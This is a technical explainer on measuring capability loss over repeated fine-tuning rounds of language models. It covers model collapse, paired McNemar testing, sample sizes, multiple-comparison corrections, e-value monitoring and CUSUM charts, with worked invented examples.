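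The model lost more accuracy on RTE than it had gained from training on it. Before any fine-tuning, it answered 81.9% of RTE questions correctly, and training on RTE raised this to 89.0%. After WikiQA, it scored 65.2%, nearly 17 points below its starting score. It is unclear from these figures how much of the loss came from a change in answer format.

A single round can also destroy most of a model's general ability, leaving little for later rounds to damage. Huang and colleagues averaged scores on four tests of general ability, covering English knowledge, Chinese knowledge, maths and programming. One round on RTE cut Llama-3-8B's average from 0.62 to 0.14 and its programming score from 0.59 to zero. One round on medical questions cut the average only to 0.45. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, the average after RTE stayed at 0.62. The task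 and training method therefore mattered far more than the number of rounds.

In a longer sequence, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the eight tasks of TRACE, a benchmark for repeated fine-tuning. Accuracy on earlier tasks sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded as the model trained on later ones. Because the decline was not smooth, evaluations after two successive rounds can lead to opposite conclusions about whether an ability has survived.

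### What a steady loss adds up to

Suppose, all the same, that a model keeps a constant fraction r of an ability in every round. After n rounds its score is

$$S_n = S_0\,r^n$$

If a model keeps 98% of its score each round (r = 0.98), it keeps 0.98^10, or about 82%, after ten rounds, so a starting score of 80 falls to about 65. It keeps 67% after 20 rounds and half after about 34. At Cursor's pace of roughly one round every five hours, ten rounds take just over two days.

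The first of these rounds lowers a score of 80 by only 1.6 points, which many tests can't distinguish from noise. All ten rounds would pass a rule that allows each new version to be at most 2% worse than the previous one. To limit the total loss to 5% over ten rounds, a team would have to hold the average loss to about 0.5% per round, or compare every version with a fixed baseline. Comparing with a fixed baseline is easier, because the loss to be detected grows with each round.

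The formula is useful for setting limits, but it can predict badly, as the measured sequences show. The model kept 73% of its RTE score after WikiQA and 80% after Winogrande, so r depends on the next task. When the tasks differ, the calculation needs a separate fraction for each round, all multiplied together, and a rebound makes one of those fractions greater than 1. A multiple-choice score that has dropped to chance has little further to fall, so on these tests the fraction should apply only to the part of the score above chance.

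A constant rate also hides when the loss happened. Nine harmless rounds and one that destroys 18% of an ability produce almost the same final score as ten rounds that each lose 2%. In the first case the team should find the bad round and undo it, but in the second it has to change the training recipe, because no single round caused the loss.

### How self-training compounds its own errors

Losses can also speed up when a model writes its own training data, because each round then damages the data as well as the weights. Researchers call the result model collapse. The founding account is Shumailov and colleagues' *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024; earlier version 2023). Xie and Hu survey later research in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026).

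The first model learns from human text, which includes rare words, unusual facts and difficult cases. These are the tails of the distribution, the many outcomes that each have a low probability. When the model generates a finite amount of text, some of these outcomes appear too rarely and others not at all. The next model trains on that text, so it gives the missing cases even less probability, and then generates the training data for the following round.

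Rare cases disappear first because a sample is more likely to miss them. If a case makes up 1% of what a model produces, the chance that it is absent from 100 samples is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a case that makes up half the output, the chance is practically zero. If the next model merely copies the frequencies it sees, a missing case can never return, and after enough rounds only one outcome survives. The review gives a result by Seddik and colleagues for such a loop: outcome i survives with probability equal to its original share, p_i. Chance alone doesn't favour any outcome, so each one's expected share stays constant from round to round. Since every share ends at either 0 or 1, the probability of ending at 1 must equal the share at the start.

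Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three sources of error: the finite sample, the limits on what the network can represent, and the imperfections of the training procedure. Developers often add a further bias when they generate the data. A low "temperature" setting makes the model favour its most probable words, and other common settings exclude improbable words. This tends to make individual answers more reliable, but it removes rare cases much faster than chance would.

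Scores can rise before a collapse because, as Xie and Hu describe, models can improve on common cases while getting worse at rare ones. If a test consists mostly of common cases, its average goes up and hides the regression. Their review doesn't plot scores by round, but a later section describes a measured rise and collapse in chained code training. To catch the early stage, a team needs a separate test of rare cases. It can also track entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities. Another section discusses how useful entropy is as a warning.

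The main objection to the prediction of inevitable collapse is that it assumes each round replaces the human data. According to Xie and Hu, several studies found that keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it could limit or prevent the decline. Bertrand and colleagues found that image models could remain stable if the first model was good enough and every round included enough real data.

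An invented example shows the effect of real data. Suppose a rare phrase makes up 1% of human text, each model learns the frequencies in its training data exactly, and cautious settings halve the phrase's share whenever the model writes. With only synthetic data, the share is 0.5% after one round and 0.03% after five. If half of each round's data is human text, the share in the training data falls to 0.75%, then 0.69%, and settles at about 0.67%. The phrase permanently loses a third of its share, but the loss stops growing because the human text contributes 0.5 percentage points every round.

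How much real data is enough remains disputed. Xie and Hu suggest at most 10% synthetic data for medical, legal and financial tasks and 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions, but they give no experiment to support those figures. They also say that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, so their ranges are not safe limits. Many self-training systems also check the answers, which the simple loop does not. Such a check can keep wrong answers out of the next round, but it can't restore a case that the model no longer produces. It may also reduce the share of hard problems further, because the model solves fewer of them.

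Xie and Hu call recovery from collapse nearly impossible, yet their emergency plan ends with a return to the last stable checkpoint. Both can be true, because a collapsed model can't recover by training on its own output, but an earlier checkpoint still has what the later model lost. Restoring the weights isn't enough if the team keeps the text that the damaged versions wrote, because the next round will train the restored model on data with the same gaps.

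## How can a real drop be told from measurement noise?

Suppose a model scores 50% on a test before a round of fine-tuning and 48% after it. The training may have damaged the model, or the drop may be due to chance, since the score depends on which questions were chosen and, if the model's answers vary between attempts, on which answers it happened to give. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapted an old statistical test to separate real drops from chance. The Amazon team wanted to know whether compressing a model to make it run faster had made it less accurate, but the method works for any two versions of a model that answer the same questions.

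### Only the flips matter

The simplest way to compare the scores is to treat them as results from two separate samples of questions. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 50%, each score has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of 1.6 points, and the difference between the two has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the model had not changed, chance alone would produce a drop of 2 points or more about 19% of the time.

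But the two versions took the same test, so a batch of unusually hard questions would have lowered both scores. If A and B are the two scores, the variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance measures how far the scores rise and fall together. Leaving it out overstates the noise, so real regressions pass for bad luck. Quinn McNemar described this problem in 1947 and solved it by ignoring every item on which the two results agree. Here is an invented example with 1,000 items:

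| | Old version right | Old version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New version right | 440 | 40 |
| New version wrong | 60 | 460 |

The 900 items with the same result contribute equally to both scores, so the 2-point difference comes entirely from the 100 flips. If the versions are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, and 60 losses are like 60 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. For b losses and c gains, the probability of a result at least this bad is

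$$p=\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Here p is about 0.028, compared with 0.19 when the scores counted as separate samples.

Kübler and colleagues call this the exact one-sided McNemar test. It is exact because it uses the coin-toss probabilities without approximation, and one-sided because it checks only for drops. A two-sided test, which also checks for improvements, would double p to 0.057, above the customary 5% limit. A team therefore has to choose between the two tests before it sees the result.

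If a new checkpoint is as good as the baseline, it should newly fail about as many questions as it newly passes, provided the baseline wasn't chosen for its score on those same questions. A team that saves twenty checkpoints and keeps the one with the best score has probably picked one that was lucky on those questions, so an equally good successor will tend to newly fail more than it newly passes. The team can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose checkpoints and another to test for regressions.

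A high p doesn't show that a version is safe. If the test had only 200 items, with 12 losses and 8 gains, the drop would again be 2 points, but p would be 0.25. For a protected task, a better check is the largest drop consistent with the data. The one-sided 95% upper limit is roughly the observed drop plus 1.645 standard errors. With 1,000 items that gives 3.6 points, so a task with an allowed drop of 5 points passes. With 200 items it gives 5.7 points, so the team can't tell whether the true drop is within the allowed 5.

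### How many items a test needs

Let f be the share of items that flip and δ the real drop in accuracy. With no real change, the difference between the scores has a variance of about f/N on N items. To detect a drop of δ with 80% probability while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, a team needs about

$$N\approx\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 f}{\delta^2}$$

items. The constant 1.645 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.842 from the 80% detection rate, which statisticians call power.

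| Share of items that flip | Items needed for a 2-point drop | Items needed for a 1-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 770 | 3,100 |
| 10% | 1,550 | 6,200 |
| 25% | 3,900 | 15,500 |

Halving the drop quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. More flips make a given drop harder to detect, because the extra losses and gains mostly cancel out and add noise. With two separate samples at 50% accuracy, detecting a 2-point drop would take about 7,700 items per version, five times as many as the paired test needs when 10% of items flip.

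The 1,000-item example was therefore a little lucky, because at 10% flips a test of that size would miss a real 2-point drop more than a third of the time. HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, would reliably detect only drops of about 6 points or more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests, based on a similar calculation for a 3-point difference. But 1,000 questions are too few to detect the small losses that accumulate over rounds. Detecting the 1.6-point first loss in the previous section's example would take about 2,400 items at 10% flips.

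### What the test found in compressed models

Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total. They first made changes that should not affect accuracy, such as repeating the run, switching the serving software or using different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of items flipped, even though the model was set to always choose its most probable word. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of additions can slightly change a result, and a change in one word can alter everything that follows. None of these four runs showed a significant drop in accuracy.

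They then tested versions that stored some of the model's numbers with fewer bits. The table gives some of the results. The "cache" is the data a model saves and reuses from text it has already processed.

| Change | Items lost | Items gained | Change in score (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, run repeated | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8B, different hardware | 327 | 363 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
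| 8B, 8-bit model | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 70B, 8-bit cache | 453 | 395 | −0.29 | 0.025 |

The 8-bit model and the 8-bit cache flipped almost the same number of items, but only the cache caused significantly more losses than gains. Dutta and colleagues had earlier treated flips on 5% or more of items as a sign of damage. That rule would flag both 8B versions but miss a compressed 70B model that lost 0.61 points with flips on only 4.2% of items. Counting flips, or even losses, is therefore not enough without also counting gains.

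The 0.29-point drop, measured on 20,282 items, is the smallest to reach significance when all the benchmarks are pooled into one test. On its own it is fairly weak evidence. Its p-value is 0.025, and with 13 compressed versions tested, a value that low will sometimes occur by chance. The same change also caused a clear drop in the 8B model, which makes this one more believable. Even if the true drop is 0.29 points, a repeat of the test would detect it only about 64% of the time.

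Another compressed 70B model fell from 57% to 18%. The drop was much smaller when the researchers spot-checked the same weights in different software, which suggested a bug in the first program. A significant p-value shows that answers got worse, but the cause could be any of those described earlier, including a serving fault.

Repeating the baseline run is also useful for fine-tuned models because it shows how many flips occur when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of control, comparing two samples from one model. If a team often finds a regression when it compares a model with itself, its procedure is at fault.

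### Combining several tasks

Testing six benchmarks separately gives six chances of a false alarm, and adding their scores together can hide a drop in one of them. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to reach a single result.

The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all tasks as if they came from one large benchmark. It has the most power when every task has deteriorated a little, but large benchmarks dominate the result. In the 70B model with the 8-bit cache, 56 of the 58 net losses came from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark that contained more than half of the items.

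The largest-drop test looks for damage to a single task. For each task it calculates

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

which is the excess of losses over gains, measured against the noise expected from that many flips. It then takes the highest z. The worst of six results will look bad even if nothing has changed, so a computer replaces each flip with a coin toss, finds the highest z, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of simulations that produce a z at least as high as the real one.

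Fisher's method, from the 1930s, calculates a separate p for each of T tasks and combines them as

$$\chi^2=-2\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p_i$$

If there is no real change, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. One very small p-value or several moderately small ones can make the sum large.

In simulations with up to 20 tasks, the researchers found that the pooled test worked best when every task had a slight loss, and the largest-drop test worked best when only one task had a loss, but a larger one. Fisher's method ranked between them in both cases. As the number of tasks grew, the undamaged ones made the damaged one harder to find.

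One compressed version of the 8B model shows how far the three can disagree:

| Benchmark | Items | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 5,761 | 79 | 83 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1,192 | 17 | 4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 30 | 26 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 5,000 | 303 | 270 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 12,032 | 138 | 163 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 756 | 10 | 3 |
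| All | 25,282 | 577 | 549 |

The pooled test gives p = 0.21 and would pass this model. The largest-drop test and Fisher's method both give about 0.013, mainly because of GPQA. This is the pattern of a hidden regression. The practical loss is doubtful, though, because the original model scored only 28.6% on GPQA, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Kübler and colleagues suggest raising an alarm if any of the three tests gives a p-value below its limit. If each limit is 5%, the risk of a false alarm could reach 15%, though it was lower in their simulations. A team that wants to keep the overall risk to 5% or less can set each limit at about 1.7%.

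Unlike compression, fine-tuning is supposed to raise some scores. In a pooled test, gains on the trained task would offset losses elsewhere, so that task should be left out. The largest-drop test and Fisher's method are safer here because an improvement on one task can't cancel losses on another. These tests account for many tasks in one comparison, but repeating the comparison after every round raises the risk of false alarms again, as discussed in the next section.

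### Smaller test sets

Items that never flip take time to run and don't affect the paired test, so Kübler and colleagues looked for a way to leave them out in advance. They ran the 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro with a little randomness in its answers. On 5,604 of the 12,032 items, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. Removing those items cut the test to little more than half its length, but kept 86% of the flips caused by one form of compression and 89% of those caused by another.

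This shortcut is riskier for fine-tuned models. Compression disturbs the whole model slightly, so it mostly affects questions that the model could barely answer. Fine-tuning can completely suppress a solid ability, as it did in the invented-biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues. A test trimmed before fine-tuning would have left out most of the old questions in that experiment, because the model always got them right.

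Putting only the always-solved items back would bias the paired test toward showing a drop, because those items can only add losses, and the always-failed items, which can only add gains, would still be missing. A team could instead keep a separate sample of always-solved items with its own limit on failures, or run the full test less often.

### Repeated answers and related questions

Many models answer with some randomness in normal use, so a model can get different scores on the same test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Scores varied most on two maths competitions with only 30 and 40 questions. On the smaller one, each question is worth 3.3 points.

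Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In Miller's example, the chance of solving a question is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The rest comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers usually added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. In one example, Wang compared two training runs from the same starting checkpoint on 500 software-repair tasks. An unpaired comparison could not separate the runs, but a paired comparison put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints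 raised this to 3.5. The drawback for early warning is that a sudden fall at the newest checkpoint counts for only a fifth of the average.

If a model gave identical answers ten times and each was counted as a separate item, 60 losses and 40 gains would become 600 and 400, and the p-value would shrink to almost nothing without any new evidence. Kübler and colleagues instead average the answers to each question and use a permutation test. A computer swaps the two versions' averages on a random selection of questions, recalculates the overall drop, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled drops that are at least as large as the real one. The test also works for scores that aren't simply right or wrong, such as ratings of a summary.

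Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness from a model's answers. At that setting, the model always picks its most probable word. Suppose it must choose between "true" and "false" and normally picks the right answer 51% of the time. At temperature zero it is always right, but a tiny change in the weights could make it always wrong, so the score can jump even when the model has barely changed.

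Related questions make a test effectively smaller than it looks. MGSM, for example, has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in the others. Miller found that the real standard error on MGSM was 1.9 times the naive figure, which assumes that all questions are independent. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, it was three times the naive figure. The coin-toss calculation also understates the noise if it treats related questions as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples each question together with all its paraphrases, and a permutation test can likewise swap whole groups of related questions.

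### Fine-tuning may flip more items than compression

Kübler and colleagues tested only compressed or otherwise altered versions of a single release, and successive fine-tunes probably differ more. The losses and gains that Harmon and colleagues counted for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B add up to flips on about 22% of questions. At that rate, detecting a 2-point drop would take about 3,400 items and a 1-point drop about 13,700. Wang's rule of thumb implies a similar rate. It puts the paired variance per question at about p(1 − p) for a typical pair of models with accuracy p, so at 50% accuracy about a quarter of the items flip.

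Replacing the underlying model can cause even more flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports losses of more than 60% in some updates, with more losses when the overall improvement was small. Its counts were high for summarisation, where small changes in a continuous score can count as losses. Such figures also depend on the denominator. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) counts losses as a share of the questions that the old version got right. In the 1,000-item example, that share would be 12%, although only 6% of all items were losses.

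A light round of training may flip far fewer items. INTELLECT-2, which barely changed in training, flipped on only 2.7% of questions, about the same share as Kübler and colleagues saw after a change of hardware. A team can measure the share of items that flipped in its own earlier rounds and use it in the sample-size formula.

### Two training runs can give different results

A paired test compares two particular checkpoints. If the team repeated the round with a different random seed, which determines, for example, the order of the training data, it would get a different checkpoint and perhaps no regression. Even a perfect test of one checkpoint can't measure this variation.

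Scores can vary widely between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* trained the same configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. In the weak run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, so missing answer lines probably explain part of the drop. Three runs are too few to measure the spread well, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

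Other studies disagree on how much seeds matter:

- *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds in reinforcement learning. It calculates that comparing two training methods would take 16 runs of each to establish a 5-point difference and about 99 to establish a 2-point one.
- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained code models with reinforcement learning on three seeds per setting. The standard deviation was at most about 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 for those with 7 billion.
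- *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks with five seeds. The variance was 18.2 on RTE, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, but only 0.07 on a task that asks whether two questions mean the same.

The losses of 17 to 24 points on RTE in the previous section are well beyond that spread, but many of the smaller differences between training methods in the literature are not well beyond it if each method was run only once.

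Seed variation matters less for deciding whether to release a checkpoint than for finding the cause of a regression. Users will get that particular checkpoint, so if it is worse, it shouldn't be released even if the seed is the reason. A paired test is enough for that decision. To learn whether the new data or training settings caused the regression, the team needs several runs. Repeating the failed round once with another seed is a useful first step that takes little compute, since a second run without the drop would suggest that the recipe can still be used.

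Even a few repeated runs are expensive for large models, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score varies between the last few checkpoints of one run. This gives a rough estimate of the noise with almost no extra training, but it would miss a case like the low-resource study's weak run if every late checkpoint in that run were equally poor.

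## How can many tasks be tracked over many rounds?

At the usual 5% significance level, a test gives a false alarm in about one in 20 comparisons where nothing has changed. A team that checks 20 tasks after each of 10 rounds makes 200 comparisons, so it should expect about 10 false alarms from a model whose performance hasn't changed. If the tasks' errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% in a single round and nearly 100% over all ten. If related tasks tend to err together, the false alarms come in clusters, but the average is still 10.

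### Corrections for a known number of tests

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. To keep the overall risk at 5% over 200 comparisons, each one must use a limit of 0.025%. This stricter limit makes real drops harder to detect. When 10% of items flip, detecting a 2-point drop with 80% probability takes about 4,700 items per task instead of 1,550.

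A team can reduce this problem by combining all the tasks in a round into one result, using one of the methods from the previous section. That leaves 10 tests, each with a limit of 0.5%. Kübler and colleagues point out that the largest-drop test and Fisher's method give different p-values depending on how the items are divided into tasks, so the team should choose the division in advance.

Another correction, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The team sorts the p-values of its 20 tasks from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.25%, 0.5%, 0.75% and so on up to 5%. It flags the last task whose p-value is within its limit, and every task before it. If the smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.7% and 3%, this method flags three tasks, whereas Bonferroni's limit of 0.25% flags only one. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is a reasonable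 way to choose which tasks to investigate after a round, when one unnecessary investigation does little harm.

A company that keeps updating a product doesn't know how many rounds there will be. It could allow half of its 5% false-alarm risk in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on, but by round 10 the limit would be about 0.005% and only very large drops would trigger an alarm.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

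Repeated testing causes even more false alarms when a team tests after every new result. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a common way of monitoring an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Each time a new result arrives, the team runs a test at the 5% significance level on the gap between the judge's scores and human scores, using a moving window of recent results. This gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing changed. In another set of 60 runs that did contain a change, 16 of the alarms came before the change.

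Li's alternative uses e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if nothing is wrong, and one way to get it is to bet on the flips. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and, before seeing each flip, stakes a fraction λ of the current total on its being a loss. The total grows by a factor of 1 + λ if the flip is a loss and shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ if it is a gain. If the two versions are equally accurate, losses and gains are equally likely, so the bets don't make money on average. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance that the total W ever gets large:

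$$P\left(W_n\ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } n\right)\le\alpha$$

With α at 5%, the team raises an alarm when the total reaches 20. The risk of a false alarm is then at most 5%, however often the team checks and however long monitoring lasts.

This protection slows detection. In the earlier example with 60 losses and 40 gains, a stake of 20% turns 1 unit into 1.2^60 × 0.8^40, or about 7.5. That isn't enough for an alarm, although the one-off test gave a p-value of 0.028. If losses stayed at 60%, the total would reach 20 after about 150 flips, while a one-off test would need about 70.

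To monitor 20 tasks with an overall 5% risk of a false alarm, the team can run a separate bet for each task and raise the threshold from 20 to 400. Li used this kind of correction to monitor user requests by topic, and compared it with a single monitor for all topics. When Li introduced a mild drop in one topic, the separate monitors detected it at all three sampling rates, while the single monitor never did.

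Confidence sequences apply the same idea to the size of the drop. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of covering the true drop at one planned look. A confidence sequence gives an interval at every look, with a 95% chance that all of them cover the true drop. If a protected task has a limit of 2 points, the team can therefore keep adding questions until the whole interval lies below 2 points, and the checkpoint passes, or above 2 points, and the checkpoint fails.

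These guarantees hold only if each bet is fair given everything the team has already seen. A question that flipped in round 1 will probably still count as a flip in round 2 if the baseline is the same, so betting on it again would count the same evidence twice. One solution is to draw new questions from a large pool each round and run both versions on them.

The alarm is also slower after a long healthy period. After 500 evenly split flips, a bettor who always stakes 20% has 0.00004 units left and would need about 650 more flips to reach 20 at the same 60% loss rate. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes e-detectors, which avoid this by starting a new bet at every moment when the change might have begun. This method replaces the lifetime limit on false alarms with control over the average time until one occurs. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) derives upper limits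 on the average detection delay without assuming a particular distribution for the scores.

### Which earlier version should be the baseline?

Any of these tests can miss a gradual decline if it compares each new model only with the one from the previous round. Suppose a task loses 0.8 points in every round and the team allows a drop of 2 points. Without measurement noise, a comparison with the previous round always shows a drop of 0.8 points and never raises an alarm. A comparison with the original model shows a drop of 0.8 points after round 1, 1.6 after round 2 and 2.4 after round 3, so it raises an alarm in round 3.

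Using the best score so far as the baseline also protects improvements made since the start, but luck alone in the highest of several noisy scores can cause false alarms. If each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the best of ten scores from an unchanged model will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The next score will then appear to break the 2-point limit about a third of the time, compared with about 8% if the baseline is a single earlier score chosen in advance. A team that wants to protect its best version should retest that version on fresh questions and use the new score as the baseline.

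Using the original model as a fixed baseline doesn't protect skills gained since, and later versions will probably flip more items relative to it, which makes small drops harder to detect. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) cites work arguing that fixed baselines may also be inadequate for AI agents that keep learning or face inputs that adapt to them. That concern applies mainly to live traffic, where users' requests change along with the model. On a fixed test, the original is the better baseline for limiting the total loss. Comparing each version with the previous round still helps identify which round caused a drop.

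### Adding up small drops

A drop too small to stand out in any single round can still show up as a run of poor scores. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds these scores up:

$$S(t)=\max\bigl(0,\;S(t-1)+d(t)-k\bigr)$$

Here d(t) is the drop from the baseline at check t, measured in standard errors, and S starts at zero. The allowance k, usually half the size of the drop the team wants to detect, stops ordinary noise from accumulating. The team raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Because S can't go below zero, past good scores don't delay the alarm.

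In the invented series below, k is 0.5, h is 5, and a real drop of about 1.5 standard errors begins in round 5.

| Round | Measured drop, d | Running sum, S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 5.1 |

The alarm comes in round 9. A separate 5% test in each round would have raised an alarm in round 7, but it would also give a false alarm every 20 rounds on average for each task. The sum last rose above zero in round 5, so the drop probably began there, and round 4 is the obvious checkpoint to return to. The size of the drop is roughly k + S/n, where n is the number of rounds the sum has been above zero. Here that is 0.5 + 5.1/5 = 1.52 standard errors.

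*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online quality control textbook, gives the average number of checks before an alarm for the same k and h. It compares CUSUM with a rule that raises an alarm only when a single score is more than three standard errors from the baseline.

| Real change, in standard errors | Single-score rule | CUSUM | CUSUM with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
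| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38.0 | 28.7 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

A team tracking 20 tasks would get a false alarm roughly every 23 rounds, compared with one every round under the uncorrected 5% rule. These figures include alarms for both improvements and drops, so a team that only looks for drops would get about half as many. The single-score rule detects very large changes slightly faster, and according to the chapter, factories often use both rules.

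The head start sets S to h/2 instead of zero. It shortens the delay in detecting a one-standard-error change by 39% and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent. This is useful in factories just after a repair that may not have worked, and likewise for a team that has changed its training data after a regression.

CUSUM also works when the loss grows. If the task that loses 0.8 points per round has a standard error of 1 point, its measured drops from the original will average 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2 over the first four rounds. With those values, S is 0.3, 1.4, 3.3 and 6.0, so the alarm comes in round 4.

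### Why the standard figures can be wrong

The published figures are calculated for a baseline that is known exactly and checks whose errors are independent. Neither condition holds if a team measures its baseline once and asks the same questions every round.

Luck makes the baseline score at least one standard error too high about 16% of the time. If the baseline is one standard error too high, every healthy checkpoint will look one standard error worse than it. According to the textbook's table, a false alarm will then come after about 10 rounds instead of 465. If the baseline is one standard error too low, a real drop of that size will look like no change and could go undetected for hundreds of rounds.

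Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, say the standard figures are reliable only if the baseline uses many hundreds of readings. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, set up a CUSUM that should have averaged 100 checks between false alarms, but the actual average varied substantially from one estimated baseline to another, even when each used 1,000 past observations. They suggest resampling the baseline data many times to see how much the estimate could vary, then setting the threshold high enough that 90% of charts average at least 100 checks between false alarms. In their simulations, this delayed real alarms only modestly.

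Lombard and Hawkins prefer a self-starting CUSUM, which updates the baseline estimate with every new score. They argue that the variation between baselines then evens out, provided the user collects fresh baseline readings after every alarm. Their argument doesn't apply to a team that keeps one original model as its baseline for months, because any error in the team's initial estimate remains. Updating the baseline is also risky in repeated fine-tuning, since a slow decline would become part of it.

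Resampling can also correct for scores that don't follow the bell curve assumed in the standard tables. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (Chatterjee and Qiu, 2009) uses it to set a separate threshold for each length of time since the sum was last zero. But resampling scores as if they were independent can't correct the error caused by reusing the same questions. If 200 questions happen to over-represent a topic on which the new training does harm, every round will exaggerate the loss in the same way, so ten rounds on those questions provide much less information than 2,000 different questions.

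Correlated errors can also delay real alarms. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) examines data in which each value depends partly on the one before, and finds that a change is hardest to detect at a particular strength of correlation. A team can reduce the problem by replacing some questions each round. It can also run its whole alarm procedure on repeated samples from an unchanged model and count the false alarms, which is safer than relying on a table.

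### Two monitoring systems in use

Documented monitoring of large models is less formal than this. The AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute (2026), in *SLAI T-Rex*, trained DeepSeek-V4 models to solve operations-research problems, such as scheduling and the allocation of resources. The team had found that too much specialist data could weaken general abilities, so it built a dashboard that logs two groups of measurements every 500 training steps. One covers the health of the training run, including the training error and numerical failures. The other covers the model's abilities:

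- perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next word, on a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles and books
- a syntax score on 200 Python problems, which checks indentation, imports and other basic features of the code
- perplexity on operations-research text, and scores on small subsets of two operations-research benchmarks

The dashboard has no automatic alarms. Engineers look at the curves and decide, for example, whether a persistent decline in syntax should lead them to pause the specialist training or inspect recent data. That flexibility helps in an experiment, but it makes the false-alarm rate impossible to calculate. The syntax test is also small. If each problem either passed or failed, and 10% of them switched between passing and failing, one check would reliably detect only drops of about 5.6 points or more. Valid syntax also doesn't mean that a program works,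 as the *ReCatcher* experiments showed when the two measures moved in opposite directions.

The system also records where each score came from. The training, conversion, deployment and evaluation stages each save a file identifying the model used, so engineers can trace a poor score back to the exact checkpoint and training run. The model name shown by a server doesn't reliably identify the version, because different versions can run under the same name.

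*GRAFITE* (Lee, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents an IBM system that turns user complaints into reusable tests. When a user gives an answer a thumbs-down, an expert decides whether the answer reveals a fault worth tracking. If so, the expert writes an "issue" with a set of tests, each containing a prompt, marking instructions and usually a reference answer. Several language models judge each new answer, and a person can overrule them. The team can run the tests on every later version of the model.

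A test based on a complaint can't show a regression at first, because the current model already fails it. Once a later version passes, the test can show whether the fault comes back. These tests are good for catching relapses but can miss new kinds of fault.

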